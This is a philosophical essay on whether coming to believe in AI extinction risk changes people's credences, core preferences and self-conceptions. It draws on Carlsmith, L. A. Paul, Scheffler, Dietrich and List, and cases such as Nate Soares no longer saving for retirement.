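Of the experiences that might convert someone, using a capable AI is the closest to Mary's first sight of red. *The Phenomenology of Getting AGI-Pilled* (Rinehart, 2026) takes its title from slang for people who have suddenly grasped how capable AI is becoming. It recounts how Nita Farahany, a law professor at Duke University, told a panel about realising that large language models can produce work that rivals a human's. As Rinehart describes it, people are startled by the machine's abilities and then find that they can't say how they differ from it. That may unsettle their view of themselves, but it isn't yet a fear of extinction.

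Farahany could have learned what the machine can do from a description. She could have learned much the same thing from an experiment in which readers failed to tell its essays from a thoughtful person's. The machine's abilities are also evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, since the argument for extinction requires AI to become extremely capable, and the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought the risk about five times as high if progress is rapid. So someone who uses a new model and becomes more worried may be reasoning well. Using the model may even give better evidence than reading about it, because users can ask their own questions instead of relying on examples chosen by the company selling it. But their worry should depend on what the model did, and a transcript would show that to someone who had never used it. The transcript would leave out what it was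 like to watch the answer appear, but that experience isn't evidence about the risk.

There is a better case that experience teaches people about the danger. Rinehart discusses Matthew Crawford, who wrote *Shop Class as Soulcraft*, and the practised feel by which a mechanic knows that a bolt is about to strip. This feel is an ability that can't be learned from a manual. It isn't itself evidence, but the mechanic can use it to get evidence about the bolt. A safety researcher who has spent thousands of hours with language models might similarly notice an evasive answer that a newcomer would miss. But mechanics can trust their feel because they have stripped a lot of bolts, and the researcher can check a hunch about an evasive answer against the model's records. Nobody has had any practice at telling AIs that would end civilisation from AIs that wouldn't, so we have much less reason to trust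 a feeling that a particular AI would.

People who have the same encounter with talking machines draw very different conclusions from it. Rinehart quotes a *New Yorker* article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus that describes how the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick classifies common responses to these machines. "Fanboys" think the models are intelligent, perhaps conscious, and will soon be superintelligent. "Curmudgeons" think there is nothing there and that only a fool would be taken in. Rinehart seems to be neither. He is impressed by the machines but does not fear that they will kill everyone. He tries to explain that fear by suggesting that we see in AI our own habit of exploiting the weak and fearing the strong.

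More than a billion people now use AI. Many of them tell pollsters that it might destroy humanity, but few seem to have adopted the AI risk worldview, so using AI is clearly not enough to convert someone. Using AI isn't necessary either, since Yudkowsky was warning about superintelligence long before anyone could hold a conversation with a machine.

### When the danger feels real

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith took the risk seriously for years before it felt real to him. In a 2023 essay he recalls first hearing about it at a picnic in 2013, from someone at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and laughing about the film *I, Robot*. Later he read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and found its argument strong enough to take seriously. But while he pictured charred cities when he thought about nuclear war, and hazmat suits and body bags when he thought about pandemics, for AI he pictured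 nano-bots, and not very well. He once looked at farmland from a bus and wondered whether he was supposed to imagine it all as computers. One night at the institute, where he had gone to work, he asked someone in the kitchen how to imagine AI killing everyone, and the person suggested "whirling knives".

Carlsmith writes that his head was convinced but his gut still expected normality, and that he met many others in the same state. At the time he thought this was a reason for doubt, because the gut can pick up on things that explicit reasoning misses. He still thinks people who profess a belief without feeling or acting on it should stop and wonder. But he now gives less weight to his gut's scepticism about AI, partly because of two cases where a lack of feeling is a poor guide.

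War is one example of believing something without fully realising it. Young men who signed up with dreams of glory might, if asked, have agreed that the trenches would be unpleasant and that some of their friends would die, but part of them did not expect it until they got there. Death is another example. Everyone knows they will die, but many people only realise it when a doctor shows them the scans and gives an estimate in months. "Realization is an art distinct from belief," Carlsmith writes, and he wants to learn in advance what he would otherwise learn from the scans.

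These comparisons show that someone can believe a thing without feeling it, and that the belief may still be true. They are less helpful for understanding what a person learns when the feeling arrives. The patient gets new information along with the shock, because "in about six months" rules out a great deal that "some day" did not. The soldier sees an actual war. Someone for whom the danger of AI suddenly feels real has usually had no comparable information or direct experience, so at most they have learned what it is like to expect an AI catastrophe, not what the catastrophe itself is like.

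Carlsmith's surprises were of this sort. He had expected language models to improve fast, yet when he first used one of the new models, part of him reacted as if he had just discovered that the technology was real. A friend suggested calling this "noticing your non-confusion". Some of what surprised him was embarrassingly simple. He had used Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured just talking to a clever machine and having it understand.

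Another example shows why such reactions need scrutiny. In April 2023 Carlsmith read a paper about 25 AI agents that threw a Valentine's Day party in a small simulated world like that of the computer game *The Sims*. He immediately felt more inclined to think he was living in a simulation himself. But a friend had told him months earlier that people would soon build things like this, and he hadn't doubted it. He suspects he was responding to how cute and human-like the agents were.

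Carlsmith uses numbers to show the problem facing a person who can foresee reactions like these. Suppose someone is 80 percent sure that a future model will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of doom at 50 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't, so their credence in doom today should be 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 10 = 42 percent. But today the model is far off and they feel calm, so they guess that they would only be at 20 percent if it were scary smart, which gives 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 10 = 18 percent. Someone else could exploit this mistake. Today the person would agree to sell, for $30 and only if the model is scary smart, a ticket that pays $100 if doom happens, because they expect the ticket to be worth $20 to them in that case. When the model arrives and frightens them, the ticket is worth $50 to them, but they have to sell it for $30.

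Someone who expects to be frightened later should either raise their credence in the danger now or decide now that the fright will be a mistake. Carlsmith recognises that either can be right. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but they should not revise their estimate in advance. With AI, he tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more, though he calls this a judgement call. He also notices that people sometimes react surprisingly little when something they feared arrives, because their everyday lives have not changed.

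Joe Carlsmith had made this sort of mistake himself. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5 percent, and the chance that people would build the kind of AI that could cause one by then at 65 percent. Together these imply about an 8 percent chance of catastrophe if such AI is built. He later realized that he expected to be much more frightened than that if he actually encountered a machine that was better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. He more than doubled his 5 percent estimate.

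It is hard to say what someone learns when the danger starts to feel real. If they had already taken everything into account intellectually, including how capable the machines would become, the feeling gives them no new evidence, and their credence should stay the same. If their credence does go up, the increase could be justified in two ways. The machine may have done something they had not fully expected, which is ordinary evidence that they could describe to anyone. Or their earlier estimate was wrong, and the fright made them recheck it. Carlsmith suspects that much of his own increased worry was of this second kind. Similarly, a pang of anxiety can send someone home to check the oven, but what they find there is what justifies believing it is on. Whether the increase comes from new evidence or a corrected estimate, a sceptic who has felt nothing can examine the same reasons.

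Carlsmith would say that realisation is still worth having, and compares a journalist who has an accurate casualty count with a soldier who knows what a casualty is. To estimate how likely AI is to kill everyone, we need the journalist's kind of knowledge. The soldier's kind helps us judge how bad those deaths would be, which also affects the expected value. David Sobel made a similar point in 1994, in a passage quoted in Villiger's (2024) survey of the literature on transformative experience. He observed that people can be vividly aware of the facts and still be "dead to the import" that they later find in them. So a person might reasonably do far more about a 10 percent risk once they feel it, while still thinking that it is 10 percent.

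Carlsmith reports that on some days he can't see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument strikes him as suspiciously specific. His friend Katja Grace suggested that people can hold only some of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts stand out at different times. If so, what feels like finally grasping the truth may sometimes be the effect of one part of the evidence standing out more that day.

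### Reading the same book twice

Imagine someone who read *Superintelligence* in 2015, followed the argument and was unmoved. In 2026 they reread it, now with a two-year-old and an AI doing much of their job, and can hardly bear to finish it. They have read arguments before, including this one, so rereading it is not a new kind of experience for them and can't be epistemically transformative on Paul's definition.

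In *Familiar transformative experiences*, Randell (2023) argues that this definition leaves out people who are transformed by experiences they have had before. Sally has tried several kinds of therapy for depression and got nothing from them. New friends encourage her to try again, and after a few sessions she feels like herself for the first time in years. Sam, who parachutes from cliffs and buildings, repeats a jump he had found nerve-wracking, finds he is calm, and realises he can handle his emotions in the rest of his life too. Patrick has lived alone before, but doing it again after a long relationship teaches him the value of independence. All three already knew what the experience was like, and Randell attributes the transformation to what had changed around it, including their friends, expectations and outlook.

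One objection is that these people changed personally without learning anything. Randell replies that they learned something about themselves and their lives that they could not have learned without the experience. Another objection is that successful therapy is a different kind of experience from unsuccessful therapy, and so was new to Sally after all. Randell answers that if we divide experiences so finely, it stops being plausible that the new ones are beyond imagining. Someone who has had a lot of failed therapy is better placed to imagine successful therapy than Mary was to imagine seeing color.

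The person rereading *Superintelligence* fits this account rather well. They already knew the argument, and having a child has changed what it means to them. They probably learn something about themselves, such as how much of their happiness depends on their child having a future. They may also notice a premise they skimmed in 2015 or see that a prediction has come true, but that is ordinary learning about AI, and the account isn't needed to explain it.

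There is reason to be careful with the idea that any familiar experience can count as transformative when a person's circumstances change. Many changes of heart would then qualify, so it would mean less to call adopting the AI risk worldview transformative. Randell accepts that this makes the class of transformative experiences less unified and thinks that is just how transformation works.

The other reason comes from the comparison with Sally. Her friends' encouragement helps explain why therapy finally worked, because therapy is supposed to make her better and support helps it do that. But an argument is supposed to show that something is true. If someone moves in with four people who work on AI safety, rereads the book, and now finds its argument overwhelming, their housemates may have pointed out things they had missed, but friendly company hasn't made the argument any sounder.

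### Could they have imagined it?

Several philosophers think that people can know a good deal about new experiences before having them. If they are right, adopting the AI risk worldview may not teach people who have prepared even what it is like to hold it. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, distinguishes not knowing which experience you will have from not knowing what it would be like. A woman thinking about having a child can't know whether her baby will sleep well or whether she will get postpartum depression, but she may still be able to know what each would be like. Harman had watched a close friend with a new baby and loved that baby herself, and when she became a parent it felt much as she had imagined. Similarly, someone wondering about AI risk may not know whether they will end up terrified or merely worried, but may have a fair idea of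 what both are like.

Kind (2018), in *What Imagination Teaches*, goes further and argues that imagining is a skill. A hiker can work out what an unfamiliar trail will be like by adding to, subtracting from and modifying memories of other trails, a process Kind calls imaginative scaffolding. Some people are extraordinarily good at this, such as the animal scientist Temple Grandin, who tests her cattle-handling equipment in her head, with different breeds and in different weather, before anyone builds it. Kind suspects that most people who fail to imagine parental love have tried for only a few minutes, which no more shows that it is impossible than a few minutes of failed practice shows that juggling is. Kind allows that Mary may be an exception, since her black and white room seems to give her nothing to build on.

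Nomy Arpaly puts more of the blame on our poor imaginations. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her view, the relevant details often don't occur to us. Few people have considered that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach, though they could have worked it out. People also overrate their imaginations, and so don't believe those who know better, as when a family dismisses a depressed relative's account of depression.

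Carlsmith says something close to this about himself. Looking back, he can't see what was so hard about imagining Siri, but smarter. He had all the pieces but hadn't put them together, as with the giraffe's coffee. So the imagination objection looks strong when applied to meeting a capable machine.

The case that imagination can replace experience is weaker for the dread. Carlsmith tried on and off for years to imagine the danger, while working among people who thought about little else, and he still says he only partly succeeded. Kind could answer that he had too little material to imagine with, since "nano-bots" is not much to build on. That may be right, but then he had to wait for experience to supply better material.

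In *Reply to Symposiasts*, Paul (2019) grants that people can train their imaginations and ought to try, but thinks they will always come up against an "epistemic wall" between observing an experience and having it. She uses the same two cases as Carlsmith. If you tell a Vietnam veteran that you know what the war was like because you have seen a graphic film about it, or tell someone with terminal breast cancer that you know what it is like to get that diagnosis because you have read a novel about it, Paul says they will not agree. She suspects that you will also sense that you are missing something. If so, Carlsmith can't learn beforehand everything that the scans would teach him. He can still set his credence now at the level the evidence supports, as his arithmetic requires, because that doesn't depend on knowing how the scans will feel.

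Paul's reply is persuasive about wars and deathbeds, but it relies on our sense that something is missing, and people may have that sense even when they had imagined the experience fairly well. Cath argues in *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* that memory is also an imperfect reconstruction. If a rough memory of one's first child is enough to know what a second will be like, it is hard to see why a rough but careful imagining must fall short. Villiger also cites a meta-analysis by Mathony and Messerli (2022), which found that people predict their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. This gives the imagination objection only limited support, because someone can predict correctly that an experience will be horrible without knowing what it will be like.

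Harman describes a mystery box that everyone enjoys and a horrible counterpart. People who open the horrible one seem less happy for a long time afterwards, so it is rational to leave it shut. Someone whose friends have all become miserable since they started worrying about AI might want to avoid the subject for the same reason. They could be right about how they would feel, but they would have learned nothing about whether AI is dangerous.

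## Does it change what a person most wants, or only what they do?

People want most things for the sake of something else, so a new belief can change what they do without changing what they most want. Someone who takes an umbrella on Monday and leaves it at home on Tuesday because the forecast has changed still dislikes getting wet. Likewise, people who come to fear AI sometimes change jobs, give money away or stop saving for old age, and from outside they seem to want different things, though their deeper aims may be the same.

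In *Where do preferences come from?*, Dietrich and List (2012) explain that the standard theory of rational choice separates "fundamental" preferences over fully described outcomes, such as arriving dry or soaked, from "derived" preferences over actions, such as taking an umbrella. On this theory, new information about what an action will lead to can change derived preferences, but fundamental ones stay fixed. Core preferences in Paul's sense are fundamental preferences that also matter enough to organise the rest of a person's wants, as many parents' preferences about their children do and a preference for staying dry does not. To find out whether someone's core preferences have changed, we need to know whether anything changed besides their beliefs about what their actions will lead to.

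### Two people who stop saving

Suppose Ruth, who is forty, can put some spare money in a pension or spend it on travel. The pension is worth 10 to her if humanity survives until she retires and nothing if it doesn't. Travelling now is worth 6 either way. If p is her credence that AI will end humanity before she retires, saving is worth 10 × (1 − p). At 5 percent that is 9.5, so she saves. Then she reads a persuasive book and her credence rises to 60 percent. Saving is now worth only 4, so she spends the money on travel. The two options are worth the same to her at 40 percent.

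Her friend Omar starts in the same position and reads the same book, but it doesn't persuade him, and he stays at 5 percent. Thinking about the end of the world does make him think about how he wants to live, though, and the quiet old age he had planned now looks dull. It is worth 6 to him instead of 10. Saving is therefore worth 0.95 × 6 = 5.7, slightly less than travelling, so he spends his money too.

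| | Credence in catastrophe | Value of a retirement | Value of saving | Value of spending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar before the book | 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 6 | Save |
| Ruth after the book | 60% | 10 | 4 | 6 | Spend |
| Omar after the book | 5% | 6 | 5.7 | 6 | Spend |
| Ruth, if her credence falls back | 5% | 10 | 9.5 | 6 | Save |

Ruth has changed only her beliefs about AI and Omar only his preferences, but their bank statements would look the same. We can tell them apart if the danger passes. If Ruth's credence falls back to 5 percent, she starts saving again. Omar doesn't, and even if he were certain that AI is harmless, saving would be worth only 6 to him, the same as travelling.

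A person's preferences can also change while their conduct stays the same. If Ruth reaches 60 percent and in the same year meets someone she wants to grow old with, a retirement might become worth 16 to her. Saving is then worth 0.4 × 16 = 6.4, and she keeps paying into her pension.

The reversal test needs care in real life. A banker who left to work on AI safety and later stopped worrying might not return to banking only because no bank would hire them after ten years away, so we should ask what they would choose if the old job were still open on the old terms. Going back isn't conclusive either, since Ruth might have stopped caring about old age while she was frightened and started again when the fright wore off. If someone has a real chance to go back and doesn't, that is good evidence that something besides their credence has changed, though going back is weaker evidence that their preferences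 never changed.

The 10 and the 6 may not be core preferences either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions an extreme saver who looks back in later life and wishes they had spent more on vacations. Ruth's 10 depends on a guess about what she will enjoy at seventy-five. If Omar's value dropped to 6 because he had met some bored pensioners, then his beliefs did change, though they were beliefs about retirement. His core preferences changed only if he now cares less than he did before about the same old age, with the same amount of company and boredom.

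### Why Nate Soares doesn't save

In an interview for the series *The Most Interesting Thing in AI*, Nate Soares told Nicholas Thompson, chief executive of *The Atlantic*, "I do not save for retirement right now." He still has a 401(k), an American workplace pension, from his time as an engineer at Google, but he hasn't paid into it for a decade, according to TechSpot's *AI safety expert stops saving for retirement* (2026). Tech Times UK's *AI Safety Leader Stops 401(k) Contributions* (2026) reports that he puts the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years at more than 50 percent.

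Anyone with Ruth's values and that credence should spend, so we needn't assume that Soares's values have changed. His current estimate can't be the whole explanation, though, since he stopped saving about ten years ago. Both outlets attribute the decision to his fear of extinction, and they are probably right, but neither quotes him giving a reason. Former employees generally can't pay into an old employer's 401(k) anyway, so what matters is that he hasn't been saving elsewhere.

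Other people have given up on retirement saving for different reasons. Tech Times UK also reports that Elon Musk said in January 2026 that retirement savings could become irrelevant within 10 or 20 years, because AI, robotics and energy would make everyone prosperous. Someone who believed Musk might close their pension out of hope, while someone who believed Soares might do it out of fear.

An older case involves nuclear war. *No Need for Retirement When Utopia Is Around the Corner* (Nielsen, 2026) quotes Daniel Ellsberg's memoir *The Doomsday Machine* on his early years at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the American military. Ellsberg and a colleague, Alain Enthoven, were in their late twenties and didn't join RAND's "extremely generous" retirement plan because neither expected to live to collect on it.

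The plan's generosity affects what we can conclude from Ellsberg's refusal to join. If an employer's contributions made a retirement worth 20 to Ruth, she would keep saving until her credence reached 70 percent. Ellsberg was therefore either very pessimistic or, like many people in their twenties, not much interested in old age. We can infer from his refusal only that his credence and the value he gave to retirement together made the plan not worth joining. To apply the reversal test, we would need to know whether he began saving once he thought war less likely.

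High credence doesn't always stop people saving, either. In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, Annapurna (2026) asked members of LessWrong, a forum where many people expect superintelligence soon. One commenter, Ustice, replied that they were trying to be more careful with money, and that even someone with an 80 percent chance of being dead in two years needs a plan for the other 20 percent. Ruth's figures favour travelling, which is worth 6, over saving, which is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, but they assume that she would be content to have travelled even if she lived to eighty-five with no money. Suppose instead that surviving in poverty would be worth −20 to her. Spending is then worth 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 20 = 0.8, and she should save. So two people who agree about AI may do opposite things because one of them dreads poverty more.

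A better sign of a change in what Soares wants might be how he spends his time. "I do everything I can to stop this eventuality," he said in the interview, quoted in *Top AI Safety Researcher Says He's Stopped Saving for Retirement* (Wilkins, 2026). That sounds like a core preference because it organises so much of his life, but a derived preference can do that too. The parents of a child with a rare disease may leave their jobs, teach themselves biochemistry and raise money for a cure. The search takes over their lives, but they can stop if the child recovers, because what they want for its own sake is still their child's health, as it was before the diagnosis.

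Soares's wish to stop dangerous AI may well be a means to other things he wants. Tech Times UK reports that he wants governments to halt the training of general-purpose AI systems in favour of narrower uses, such as cancer research and safer self-driving cars. Many AI enthusiasts want the same cures and safer roads, but disagree with him about how to get them.

But a derived preference can become a core one. Some of those parents might keep the charity going for twenty years after their child recovers, because by then they care about the other families or love the work. Soares has worked on AI alignment for more than 12 years, long enough for something similar to have happened to him. We could find out whether it has only if he stopped believing in the danger.

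### Yudkowsky's change of sides

Soares's co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky, seems to have changed more dramatically. He once wanted to hasten superintelligence and now wants the world to stop trying to build it. A person can make this change without altering any of their values. Suppose a superintelligence that shares human values is worth 100, one that doesn't is worth −100, and building neither is worth 0. Someone who gives superintelligence a 90 percent chance of turning out well will value building it at 90 − 10 = 80, and will want to hurry. The value becomes negative once their credence falls below 50 percent. At 5 percent it is 5 − 95 = −90, and they will want to stop anyone building it.

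They might want to wait even when the odds are good, if they think another fifty years of research would raise the chance of a good outcome from 90 to 99 percent. This is roughly Yudkowsky's position, since he still wants an aligned superintelligence eventually. He has become far more pessimistic about what would happen if anyone built superintelligence now, but the future he hopes for seems much the same.

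Yudkowsky has in effect told us how he would respond if the danger went away, which is useful evidence but not as good as watching him respond. After decades of warning people, he might ask for far more proof that a proposed solution to alignment works than he would have when he was young. It would be hard to tell whether he had learned to be cautious, which is a matter of belief, or had come to dislike AI itself.

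We can imagine a convert whose core preferences do change. They begin by fearing extinction, spend years reading about what superintelligence might do, and end up wanting humans to run their own affairs with nothing smarter around, however safe and kind it might be. This person and Yudkowsky could sign the same petition, but if someone solved alignment, only Yudkowsky would be glad to see a superintelligence switched on.

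### If there were no one after us

Ruth's story assumes that changing her credence doesn't change the value of anything else. But the philosopher Samuel Scheffler suggests that a belief about extinction could make people stop caring about much of what now matters to them.

In *The Afterlife*, Scheffler (2012) uses "afterlife" to mean the lives of other people after our own deaths. He asks us to suppose that we will each live a normal span but know that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He expects that most of us would feel profound dismay, see less reason to pursue many of our projects, invest less feeling in them and be less convinced that they were worthwhile.

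Scheffler takes cancer research as an example. A cure may be decades away, and it would be valuable because it would help large numbers of people over a long time, so the asteroid would remove most of the point of looking for one. The same goes for much science, political activism and institution-building. He also doubts that people would be as keen to have children. He thinks comforts and pleasures would suffer least, though he isn't sure what would be comforting in such a world. Our own deaths don't have this effect, since scientists cheerfully work on cures they don't expect to live to see. He concludes that in some respects other people's survival matters more to us than our own.

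Suppose Scheffler is right, and someone who becomes certain that AI will end humanity loses interest in their life's work. Their core preferences may still be the same. A cancer researcher who gives up still wants just as much to spare people from cancer, but no longer thinks research will help.

Things that people value for their own sake are harder to classify. In a reply to Scheffler, Harry Frankfurt held that these would keep their value. Altshuler's *Bootstrapping the Afterlife* quotes his example of an artist who may find producing a marvellous painting "enormously satisfying" even if nobody will be around to admire it after doomsday. *How the Afterlife Matters*, a set of study questions from Oxford University Press, adds music and friendship to Frankfurt's list. If he is right, expecting extinction would take away the value of things people wanted as a means to something in the future,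 but would not change their core preferences.

Altshuler replies that someone can value something without valuing the work of making more of it. He imagines Frankfurt alone on an island with a quill and a scroll, certain that the sea will swallow the island soon after he dies, before any explorer finds it. Altshuler suspects that most of us wouldn't write Frankfurt's reply to Scheffler in that situation, even if we still thought philosophy was worthwhile in itself. He argues that making something usually includes making it for an audience. Altshuler recognises that the island removes Frankfurt's living readers as well as his future ones, so the example can't show that future readers are the ones who matter.

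Still, Altshuler's reply points to something Frankfurt's division leaves out. A person can value an activity for its own sake, but only on a certain condition. Timmerman's *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad* describes a brilliant playwright who learns, while working on a masterpiece, that soon after her death nobody will ever read, write or perform a play again. She might stop writing, even though she never wrote plays to keep humanity going. Similarly, people don't play chess to have an opponent, but a game loses its point when the opponent leaves. Perhaps she had always wanted to write plays that belonged to a living tradition, and never noticed that the tradition mattered to her because she took it for granted. If astronomers then announce that the asteroid will miss, she goes back to writing. She never acquired a new core preference, although for a while she lost the thing she most wanted to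 do.

Scheffler says that a mineral deficiency in our diet might also make us lose confidence in the value of what we do, but it would only be a cause, whereas the disappearance of humanity would strike us as a *reason* why other things no longer mattered so much. If the playwright stops writing because she sees a reason to, her interest should return when the reason goes. If the news instead leaves her too depressed to be interested in anything, the belief has changed her without giving her a reason to change, and her interest may not return when the news turns out to be false.

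Some reactions to expected extinction may be mistakes. Timmerman imagines Alice, who is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition when she learns that everyone on Earth has become infertile. The sculpture was always going to melt by dawn, and the same guests will enjoy it just as much. Timmerman thinks she would be misguided to find it less worth making. He also argues that most people's projects are mainly for the benefit of people already alive, and that people who lose other projects could take up comparably meaningful ones. Susan Wolf, another of Scheffler's critics, thinks that humanity could "snap out of it" after the initial shock and go back to creating beauty and helping each other, according to a review of *Death and the Afterlife* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. So someone who despairs over AI and gives up painting might take it up again without becoming any more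 optimistic. This would suggest that their values had not changed and that they had misjudged what those values implied.

We can only guess how people would in fact react. Lerner (2015), in a review of *Death and the Afterlife*, points out that Scheffler refers to no psychological research. People who expect AI to end humanity are about the closest we can get to his imagined subjects, but most of them are not certain it will happen. To someone who puts the chance of extinction at 30 percent, cancer research still has roughly 70 percent of the value it would otherwise have. Believers also expect to die in the catastrophe themselves. Altshuler observes that learning of one's own approaching death upsets many projects, since people choose projects with a rough idea of how much time they have. A believer who abandons a novel that would take ten years to write may do so because they expect to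 die within five years.

The biggest difference is that nobody in Scheffler's story can stop the asteroid, whereas Soares says that an AI catastrophe isn't inevitable. Ellsberg couldn't believe that the world would long escape nuclear war, yet he found his responsibility "an enlivening burden" and remembered that his colleagues felt they were "in the most literal sense working to save the world". People who expect a disaster they might prevent lose some projects but gain a very absorbing one.

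Taking up that project need not involve a new core preference. Scheffler thinks most of us already want humanity to continue, and he notes that few people would add up all the future joy and suffering before deciding whether the end of the world was a bad thing. Frankfurt suggested that natural selection may have given us this desire, but, as Scheffler says of the desire for descendants, an evolutionary explanation doesn't show that a desire isn't genuine. If Scheffler is right, somebody who leaves banking to work on AI safety may be acting on a desire they always had but never needed to do anything about.

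### Preferences that change without new information

Ruth and the playwright respond to new information. Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, argue that people's preferences can also change when they learn nothing of importance. For example, a businessman survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, although he presumably already knew about poverty. Drivers stopped liking SUVs when climate change became a prominent political issue, although they already knew that SUVs burned a lot of fuel.

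On their account, every option has many properties, and a person ranks options only by the properties that motivate them at the time. In the 2011 version, the value of an option x is the sum of its values on those properties: u(x) = Σ vⱼ(xⱼ), where j runs over the motivating properties.

Suppose someone is choosing between a job in finance, which scores 9 for income and 1 for protecting humanity's future, and a job in AI safety, which scores 4 and 8. If only income motivates her, she prefers finance, 9 to 4. If protecting the future starts to motivate her as well, she prefers AI safety, 12 to 10 in total. She always knew that the safety job did more to protect people, and her credence in a catastrophe needn't have changed. Omar's change has the same structure, since the comforts of old age came to appeal to him less.

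Economists who believe preferences are fixed could reply that the businessman did learn something in the crash, such as how suddenly life can end. Dietrich and List answer that new information explains some changes like his but not all. For example, a poor person who becomes rich may stop caring about poverty without forgetting anything they knew about it, and it is hard to see what new information would explain that. The economists' explanation would also require people to have given some probability in advance to every possibility that later moved them, and to have had settled preferences about all of them.

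The reply seems stronger for someone who has just discovered what it is like to fear for their life. Paul thinks that learning what an experience is like can change a person's values. She might therefore say that the convert had learned something, while Dietrich and List might say of the same conversion that something the convert already knew had begun to motivate them. On both accounts, the convert now wants different things.

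Whether such a change reaches a person's core preferences depends on what we count as core. Dietrich and List hold that a person's "weighing relation", a ranking of every combination of properties that might motivate them, stays the same throughout. In their example, someone choosing a cake ranks sweet and healthy first, then only healthy, then only sweet, then neither. On a day when only sweetness motivates them, they are indifferent between a sweet, healthy cake and a sweet, unhealthy one. When health begins to matter to them too, they pick the healthy one, but their weighing relation has not changed.

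It makes sense to say that someone's core preferences have changed when something as large as the welfare of strangers starts or stops motivating them, and the change lasts. One could instead conclude that the banker who moves to AI safety hasn't changed at the deepest level, since she was always disposed to make that choice if the future of humanity came to matter to her. But on that view almost nobody could change at the deepest level, because the weighing relation covers every set of concerns a person could have and would stay the same through nearly any conversion, including Saul's.

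### A student who became less altruistic

Nathan's *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* is a first-person account of such a change. Nathan, a university student, posted it on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. He was responding to Joe Carlsmith's essay on how people can believe in AI risk intellectually but not on a gut level. He wrote that about six months earlier he had realised on a gut level that he would die one day, probably well before he wanted to. In the same period, he also came to believe on a gut level what he already believed intellectually about advanced AI and extinction.

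Although the disaster now felt real to him, he reported a substantial decrease in his altruistic motivation "in favour of self-preservation". His motivation to work fell dramatically, he became depressed and thought less clearly, and he got worse at judging which causes deserved priority. He put off his exams and ran his university's effective altruism group badly. He did examine his beliefs about AI much more closely, and he told Carlsmith in the comments that his opinions on AI safety were probably somewhat better for it, but that this small improvement wasn't worth the harm.

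A change in credence doesn't explain this well. Nathan describes his gut catching up with his head, and nothing in his account suggests that he came to think extinction more likely or other people's deaths less important. In Dietrich and List's terms, his own survival began to motivate him more and other people's welfare less. His is the clearest case here of someone's motives changing while their stated beliefs stayed much the same.

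Nathan gives reasons to be careful about generalising from his experience. He has a history of ruminative obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), in which people get stuck on distressing thoughts, and he advises others who have it not to engage with unpleasant beliefs on a gut level. Other difficulties in his life had probably made him more vulnerable to depression. He had also always been good at acting on beliefs he didn't feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. He began to feel the danger of AI in the same period as he began to feel that he would die, and the feeling that he would die could by itself make anyone more concerned with self-preservation.

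Depression might account for much of the rest. Dietrich and List allow for an extremely inert person, who isn't motivated by any property of any option and is therefore indifferent between them all. A depressed person can come close to this. Depression would explain why Nathan lost interest in work in general, but it would not so easily explain why altruism came to matter less to him relative to self-preservation.

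Nathan also still seems to value what stopped motivating him. He lists his reduced altruism as a downside and judges the episode partly by how much less good he expects to do for others. Paul's vampires, by contrast, are delighted with their new preferences and recommend them to their friends. According to Scheffler, valuing something involves believing that it is valuable, being prone to certain emotions about it, and treating it as a reason for acting. Nathan apparently kept the belief that helping others is valuable but lost some of the motivation that normally goes with it.

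That is more than a change in his forecast but less than a complete change in what he most wants. If his altruism returned when his depression lifted, while he still thought AI was as dangerous as before, illness would be the most likely explanation. If he recovered but still put his own survival first, and no longer minded doing so, his core preferences would have changed.

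## Does it change who people take themselves to be?

A person can keep every core preference and still come to see themselves differently. A man who has always wanted to help the sick may want nothing new after he qualifies as a nurse at forty. But he now says "I'm a nurse" when strangers ask about him, feels guilty about missing a shift, and notices when someone on the bus looks ill. Paul's definition of personal transformation covers his case, because it also includes changes in how people define themselves.

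Someone who comes to believe in AI existential risk might change in the same way. They might begin to judge their weeks by whether they helped prevent a catastrophe, and feel that giving up would betray who they are. The change has to affect something they regard as central to themselves. A new job isn't enough, since plenty of people do a job for years without it becoming part of who they are.

### What people treat as central

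Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, ran five online studies with American adults to find out which mental traits people regard as most essential to a person. In one, 148 people read about Jim, an accountant who survives a car crash because surgeons replace the damaged part of his brain with stock tissue. They rated how far they agreed that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average was 2.3 among those who read that he thought and acted as before, and 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects. It was 3.7 if he had lost his memories, 3.7 if he had lost all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his conscience.

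In another study, 118 people imagined that someone had come back to life in a new body with their true self intact. Given pairs of traits, they chose which of the two was more likely to have survived. They picked honesty in 89 percent of its pairings, intelligence in 38 percent and ambition in 33 percent. They picked each of the ten moral traits more often than any of the ten non-moral ones.

Strohminger and Nichols suspected that people might judge their own identity differently from their friends', with their own desires and memories counting for more. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, tested this by asking 292 people to imagine changes in 40 of their own characteristics. The table shows average ratings from three of these studies on scales from 0 to 100, where a higher number means the person would be less themselves.

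| Kind of trait | A pill removes someone's trait | A friend's trait has changed after 40 years | One's own trait changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |

People seem to judge changes in themselves by much the same standard as changes in others, and by that standard a new career goal counts for rather little. Participants thought a pill would change someone by 36 percent if it removed their wish to be a doctor and by 64 percent if it removed their empathy. A programmer who now wants to work on AI safety would not seem a very different person for that reason alone.

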